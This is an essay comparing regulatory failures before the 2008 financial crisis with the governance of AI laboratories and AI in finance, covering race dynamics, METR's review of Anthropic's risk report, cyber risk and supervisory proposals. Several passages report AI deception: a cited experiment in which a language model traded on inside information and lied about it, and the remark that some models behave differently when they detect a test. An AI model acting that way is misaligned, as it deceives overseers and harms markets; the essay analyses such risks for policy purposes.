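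A simple model with invented numbers shows how AI laboratories could believe their own warnings and still race. Two laboratories compete for a market worth 100. At equal speed each gets 50, but if one slows down alone, it gets 10 and its rival gets 90. Each would lose 1,000 in a disaster. The probability of disaster is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does, and 2% if both slow down. A laboratory's expected result is its share of the market minus the probability of disaster times 1,000, so if both race, each gets 50 − 0.10 × 1,000 = −50.

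| | The rival races | The rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory races | −50 | 0 |
| This laboratory slows down | −80 | 30 |

Each laboratory does better by matching its rival, whether the rival slows down or races. Publishing a warning doesn't change these payoffs, but a rule that binds both laboratories moves them both from a payoff of −50 to 30, which is a good reason to ask for one. If they thought disaster impossible, as the bankers more or less did, each would do better to race whatever its rival did, and neither would want a rule.

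The result would change if a disaster cost each laboratory more than 4,000, because a laboratory would then gain by slowing down even if its rivals did not. A laboratory may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals, so that the world would be less safe if it fell behind. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes this as half of Anthropic's founding thesis, which holds that powerful AI is coming anyway, so companies that care about safety must be at the front. The other half is that competing on safety will lead rivals to improve theirs. Dubach thinks this second half now conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company that investors valued at $380 billion by February 2026. J.P. Morgan's example also gives reason for doubt, because its restraint over mortgages saved the bank but rivals did not follow. A careful AI laboratory might not even save itself if another one caused a disaster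 large enough to reach everybody.

Until recently the AI industry mostly asked to set and check its own safety rules. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported self-regulation and had signed voluntary commitments. It also reported that they had sometimes tested each other's models before release. That is more mutual inspection than Duhon could get from rival banks, but it depends on goodwill, and the two companies' leaders were by then feuding in public. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* concludes from the experience of finance that self-regulation is necessary but not enough, because every firm can manage its own risks adequately while nobody manages the risk to the whole system.

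By November Amodei was asking for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, given how hard the inventors of Bistro lobbied over bank capital, but they wanted looser rules, and Amodei is asking for stricter ones that would bind his own company.

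Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend). A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than a speech. Its effect on safety may be slight, however, as forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) supported a slowdown but said it would probably be hard, both practically and politically. Another article, *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026), cited fierce competition among companies and between the United States and China, and called for a global agreement.

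The best test so far of a laboratory's self-assessment is an October 2026 review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

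The rating agencies' assumptions about mortgages had a similar weakness. MacKenzie thinks they might have been perfectly appropriate if the world had stayed as it was in 2002. Likewise, the laboratories are in the business of improving their models, and a safety case that relies on the models' limited capabilities stops being valid as they improve.

METR was at least able to see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view.

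## What regulators missed before 2008 and what they face with AI

METR saw Anthropic's unpublished examples because the company agreed to show them. Bank regulators can legally require banks to hand over information, yet the losses of 2007 and 2008 surprised nearly all of them.

### Derivatives outside the rules

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, opened a public consultation on whether privately traded derivatives needed more oversight in areas such as record-keeping, disclosure and capital. She proposed no new rules. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, the Treasury secretary and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected the same day. They feared that even asking might cast doubt on whether existing contracts were legal. That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital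 Management, which had enormous derivatives positions, came so close to collapse that a group of banks put in $3.6 billion to keep it going. Congress still barred the CFTC from acting for several months, and Born left in 1999. In December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act removed most such contracts from oversight by both the CFTC and the SEC.

In *What risks and challenges do credit default swaps pose to the stability of financial markets?*, Brown (2010) described the result from inside the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Neither agency had broad authority over credit default swaps, the most common credit derivative. Banking regulators could see what the banks they supervised were doing but had no consistent data on the rest of the market, including the insurer AIG. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised the whole AIG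 group, mainly looked after savings banks.

A legal mandate would not have been enough, however. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had authority over most credit default swaps, as Brown notes, but Britain still had to rescue several of its banks.

In October 2008 Greenspan told a House committee that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. He conceded that credit default swaps had serious problems but still defended most other derivatives. His presumption had mattered more than any single rule, because a regulator who trusts banks to look after themselves has little reason to collect data that might show otherwise.

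### Hidden holdings and borrowed judgements

Banks also held risk that their balance sheets did not show. They set up structured investment vehicles (SIVs), companies that borrowed cheaply for a few weeks or months and bought longer-term securities that paid more, including mortgage-backed ones. Because the vehicles owned the securities, the banks held little or no capital against them. In the summer of 2007, lenders stopped renewing the loans, and many banks took the securities onto their own balance sheets rather than let their vehicles fail. That December, Citigroup took on $49 billion in assets that a regulator checking only its balance sheet a year earlier would have missed.

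Few outsiders paid attention to structured investment vehicles (SIVs) before the crisis. In *Silos and silences*, Tett (2010) searched a database of 116 million press articles from January 2000 to July 2007 and found fewer than 200 that mentioned SIVs, all in specialist publications.

Many bank directors relied on credit ratings. Peter Kurer, a board member of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost heavily on super-senior tranches, told the FT that most of the board had not even heard the term "super-senior" before the summer of 2007. The bank's risk staff had said that these instruments were AAA, like US government bonds, and "people did not ask too many questions". Regulators relied on the same ratings when they let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so if an agency misjudged how likely loans were to default together, the capital requirements were wrong too.

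Regulators trusted banks' own models too. From 2004 the SEC let the largest American investment banks use those models to calculate how much capital they needed if they agreed to its supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme in September 2008, after Lehman Brothers failed, and called it fundamentally flawed because banks could opt in or out.

### Silos among the regulators

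Even diligent officials usually saw only part of the financial system. Tett describes American agencies that sometimes seemed to compete with one another, and European agencies whose oversight stopped at national borders. Britain had put its supervisors into a single body, the FSA, but separated them from the Bank of England. The Bank's economists discussed the money supply but rarely connected it with the boom in CDOs. The FSA's supervisors examined one bank at a time and did not usually draw conclusions about the whole system. Paul Tucker, then head of markets at the Bank, did link CDOs and SIVs to the money supply in a 2006 speech, which Tett remembers mainly because such speeches were so rare.

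Many officials shared the bankers' belief that spreading risk made the financial system safer. In April 2006 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote that spreading credit risk had made the system more resilient. Claudio Borio and William White, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, were among the few who publicly questioned this view.

Of all these failures, Tett puts most weight on the silos and on "social silence", an idea she takes from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu thought elites keep their position partly because some subjects seem too dull or technical for anyone else to discuss. Tett sees "a grain of truth" in the explanations that blame free-market ideology, lobbying or deliberate concealment, but she thinks better rules alone will not fix finance.

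Born's case only partly fits this account. The most senior financial officials in the United States discussed derivatives openly in 1998 and chose not to regulate them, a decision that seems to have come more from ideology than from silos. Public silence may have made the decision easier, since few voters knew about it.

Tett also thinks better data might have helped. In 2009 the ECB and the Banque de France published studies showing that a small group of dealers were largely insuring one another. She argues that regulators might have noticed the build-up of risk at AIG if they had had such studies five years earlier. Naked Capitalism's *Gillian Tett Exhibits Undue Faith in Data and Models* (2012) objected to a later column of hers, saying that better data would not have let anyone predict the effects of a Greek default. Both views can be right. A register of contracts would have shown how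 much super-senior risk AIG had insured, which was alarming enough to justify questions, but not how many American homeowners were about to default.

### Tett on regulators and AI

The third risk in Tett's 2023 column in The Irish Times was "regulatory gaps". She thinks this is a polite way of saying that regulators are out of their depth with AI and unsure who should oversee it. She was also struck by how little public debate there had been since Gensler and Bailey's paper. That lack of debate sounds like the social silence she had found around credit, although she does not draw the comparison in the column.

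It is still undecided who should oversee AI. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh announced a task force on what AI means for the Fed's work on employment and inflation. Judge (2026) points out in *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* that Warsh's statement left out financial stability. An institution that studies AI's effects on the economy but leaves the workings of the financial system to another body could repeat the split between the Bank of England and the FSA.

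In her May 2026 column, Tett cited a Cambridge survey of 628 finance companies, AI companies and regulators, which found that 81% of private finance groups use AI. She wrote that regulators' adoption, "and thus knowledge", was half that of the firms they oversee, and called this worrying.

In the survey, published in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 20% of regulators reported advanced use of AI, half the 40% share among firms. The gap looks a little narrower given that about 51% of the 130 regulators were at least running pilots. Using AI is also a poor measure of understanding it, since an official who drafts letters with a chatbot may know nothing about a bank's credit model.

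Other answers support Tett's worry more directly. Among the regulators, 48% said a lack of training held back their own use of AI. While 78% thought it important or critical to their objectives that firms can explain what their models do, only half of the firms had adopted methods for doing so. Respondents also disagreed about who should answer for a failure. Regulators most often placed the main responsibility on the financial firm, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed. A faulty shared model could do most of its damage before they resolved that disagreement.

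In May, Tett mainly argued that AI had not yet brought finance either the "profit nirvana" its evangelists had predicted or the doom others had warned of. Only 40% of respondents reported higher profits, and 43% saw no change. Firms mostly used AI in the back office, which limits the immediate danger because a poorly written internal memo does not move markets. But 54% of firms were also trying or using it to model credit risk, where Gensler's example of a faulty mortgage model would apply.

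Tett also mentions, without comment, that Michelle Bowman, a vice-chair of the Fed, wants more "flexibility" in how regulators evaluate banks' risk models. The SEC's experience with investment banks is a reason to treat this with some suspicion.

### Attacks on the financial system

By September Tett was writing about AI-enabled sabotage, in a column The Straits Times carried as *How can we tackle AI's financial risks?* (2026). At the UN General Assembly in New York, some investors worried about AI shares and data-centre debt, but many delegates asked whether people would use AI to launch devastating cyberattacks on infrastructure such as financial markets. The subheading describes bureaucrats working out of public sight "to fight digital fire with fire". Tett considered a possible US-China hotline on AI risks a small, symbolic step in the right direction.

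*When machines attack*, a September 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, explains that the latest AI models can find serious software flaws and develop ways to exploit them without human help, so an attack requires less expertise, time and money. The Next Web's *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* adds that the labour of running an attack used to limit how many targets a group could work on at once.

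Defenders have the harder task because an attacker needs to breach only one of the systems they protect. If an attacker tries 1,000 systems, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being breached, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Few criminals once had the resources to make 1,000 careful attempts, but AI greatly reduces what is needed. If the breached system belongs to a supplier that many banks share, the attacker may reach all of those banks.

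An attacker can look for the weakest point and strike when markets are already under strain, whereas a fall in house prices is not deliberate. Past data are therefore an even worse guide to attacks than they were to mortgages. But the same AI models also help banks find and fix their own flaws before attackers do, an advantage that holders of super-senior tranches did not have.

### What the authorities could do

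Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders. In August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) published his letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, in which he treated cyber risk as the most immediate concern about advanced AI and asked governments to prioritize the safe release of models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026), he also wants firms to prepare for several institutions or suppliers failing at once, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no operating system.

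A bank can do that without understanding how the attacker's model works, which makes it one of the more practical suggestions. But The Next Web notes that the FSB cannot compel anyone to follow it. The board's recent draft list of 12 sound practices for using AI is also something that firms "can consider adopting", according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*.

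Tett reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, one of the FSA's successors, offers financial technology firms free computing power and data if they test their products in its "supercharged sandbox", following a pilot scheme with the chipmaker Nvidia. Watching these tests should teach officials something about AI and help them catch some bad products early. The sandbox is less suited to detecting systemic risk, because a product can work well in isolation and still cause trouble when a hundred firms use it. The FSA made much the same mistake when it examined banks one at a time.

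In a 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that authorities can do little to slow the spread of AI, because a bank that adopts it gains an advantage and its rivals must follow. They also argue that the usual penalties, such as fines and lost bonuses, do not deter an algorithm. They cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and lied about it, even though researchers had told it to obey securities law. They conclude that supervisors need their own AI.

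One proposal would connect the supervisor's system directly to the banks' systems, so that the supervisor could query each bank's AI about how it would respond to a shock. If the responses showed that ten banks' systems would all sell the same bond, the supervisor would learn of the danger before the sale. This would address the problem Tett found in 2006, when each trading desk knew its own deals but nobody could add them up. The proposal assumes that the systems would act in a crisis as their test responses indicated, but some models behave differently when they detect a test.

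Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning as a way around the laws that stop authorities from sharing data. Each authority trains a model on its own records and shares only the resulting weights, which the group combines into a joint model. Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident when they say there is practically no way to recover the records from the weights, because researchers have reconstructed training data from the updates that such schemes exchange.

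Their boldest proposal is for central banks to set up facilities that release money automatically, because an AI-driven run may be over before a committee can meet. But a bank's AI could learn what triggers the money and take more risk, expecting to receive it. Brunnermeier relies less on matching the speed of private AI. Besides separate trading venues, he recommends simpler and more robust rules for central banks.

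Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a first-rate AI system would cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and doubt that most authorities could afford to build one. They suggest working with a domestic supplier, which helps only countries that have a good one. In the Cambridge survey, 48% of regulators and 76% of firms already used OpenAI's models. A supervisor that uses the same models as the banks it supervises could easily end up with the same blind spots.

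*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (2026), a working paper by the legal scholar Philipp Paech for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares financial regulation before and after the crisis with the task that digital regulators now face. It concludes that governing the digital economy will take resources on the scale of the reforms that followed 2008. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech argues that regulators should require disclosure before they need it, treat activities with the same risks alike whatever their legal form, and prepare for emergencies. A rule based on activities rather than legal form would have covered structured investment vehicles, which did much of what banks do but were not legally banks.

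Paech contrasts the improvised handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank. This is a little generous to the officials of 2023, who still had to decide over a weekend to protect deposits above the insured limit. His argument that AI will be harder to regulate than banking is more convincing. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree that they wanted stability, but governments disagree about what they want from digital regulation. The European Union has already postponed its toughest obligations on high-risk AI systems, some until 2028.

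### Buffers and overconfidence

The most important reform after 2008 made large banks hold more capital and other funds that can absorb losses. Mendonca and Baily (2026) explain why regulators cannot simply extend this requirement to AI. A bank's assets have values, so a regulator can estimate how much the bank would lose in a slump and require it to hold enough to cover that loss. An AI system consists of training data, weights and computing capacity, and holding money against them would not correct the system's errors.

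Mendonca and Baily instead want regulators to identify the AI suppliers that finance cannot do without and require those suppliers to prove that customers could switch to a substitute. They would also limit how much a bank may depend on one supplier, much as existing rules limit how much it may lend to one borrower. They think the financial risk is manageable with such measures, and they worry more about jobs.

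Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, but their substitute, a second model, helps only if it fails differently from the first. Two models that learned from the same records may misjudge the same borrowers. Bailey's bare-metal recovery comes closer to capital because it works against many kinds of attack, but it doesn't help when a model keeps running and gives bad advice. The bank's ordinary capital is still the last defence against those losses, and regulators could ask for more of it where lending depends heavily on a shared model.

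Tett has also warned against expecting too much of officials. In September 2011, in a passage quoted in Tax Research UK's *For someone of supposedly sound judgment this analysis* (2011), she wrote that moral authority had passed from bankers to bureaucrats after an era of "banker hubris", and that "an age of bureaucrat hubris creates new risks." Tax Research UK replied that it could hardly find the regulation she was worried about, because Britain's main banking reform would not take effect until 2019 and bonuses were as large as ever. This was a fair complaint about the pace of reform, but it does not answer her point about overconfidence, which the IMF had shown in 2006 when it praised risk dispersion. A supervisor with its own AI system would also be tempted to be overconfident. If the system rated the banks as safe, officials might ask as few questions as the UBS board did about its AAA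 tranches.
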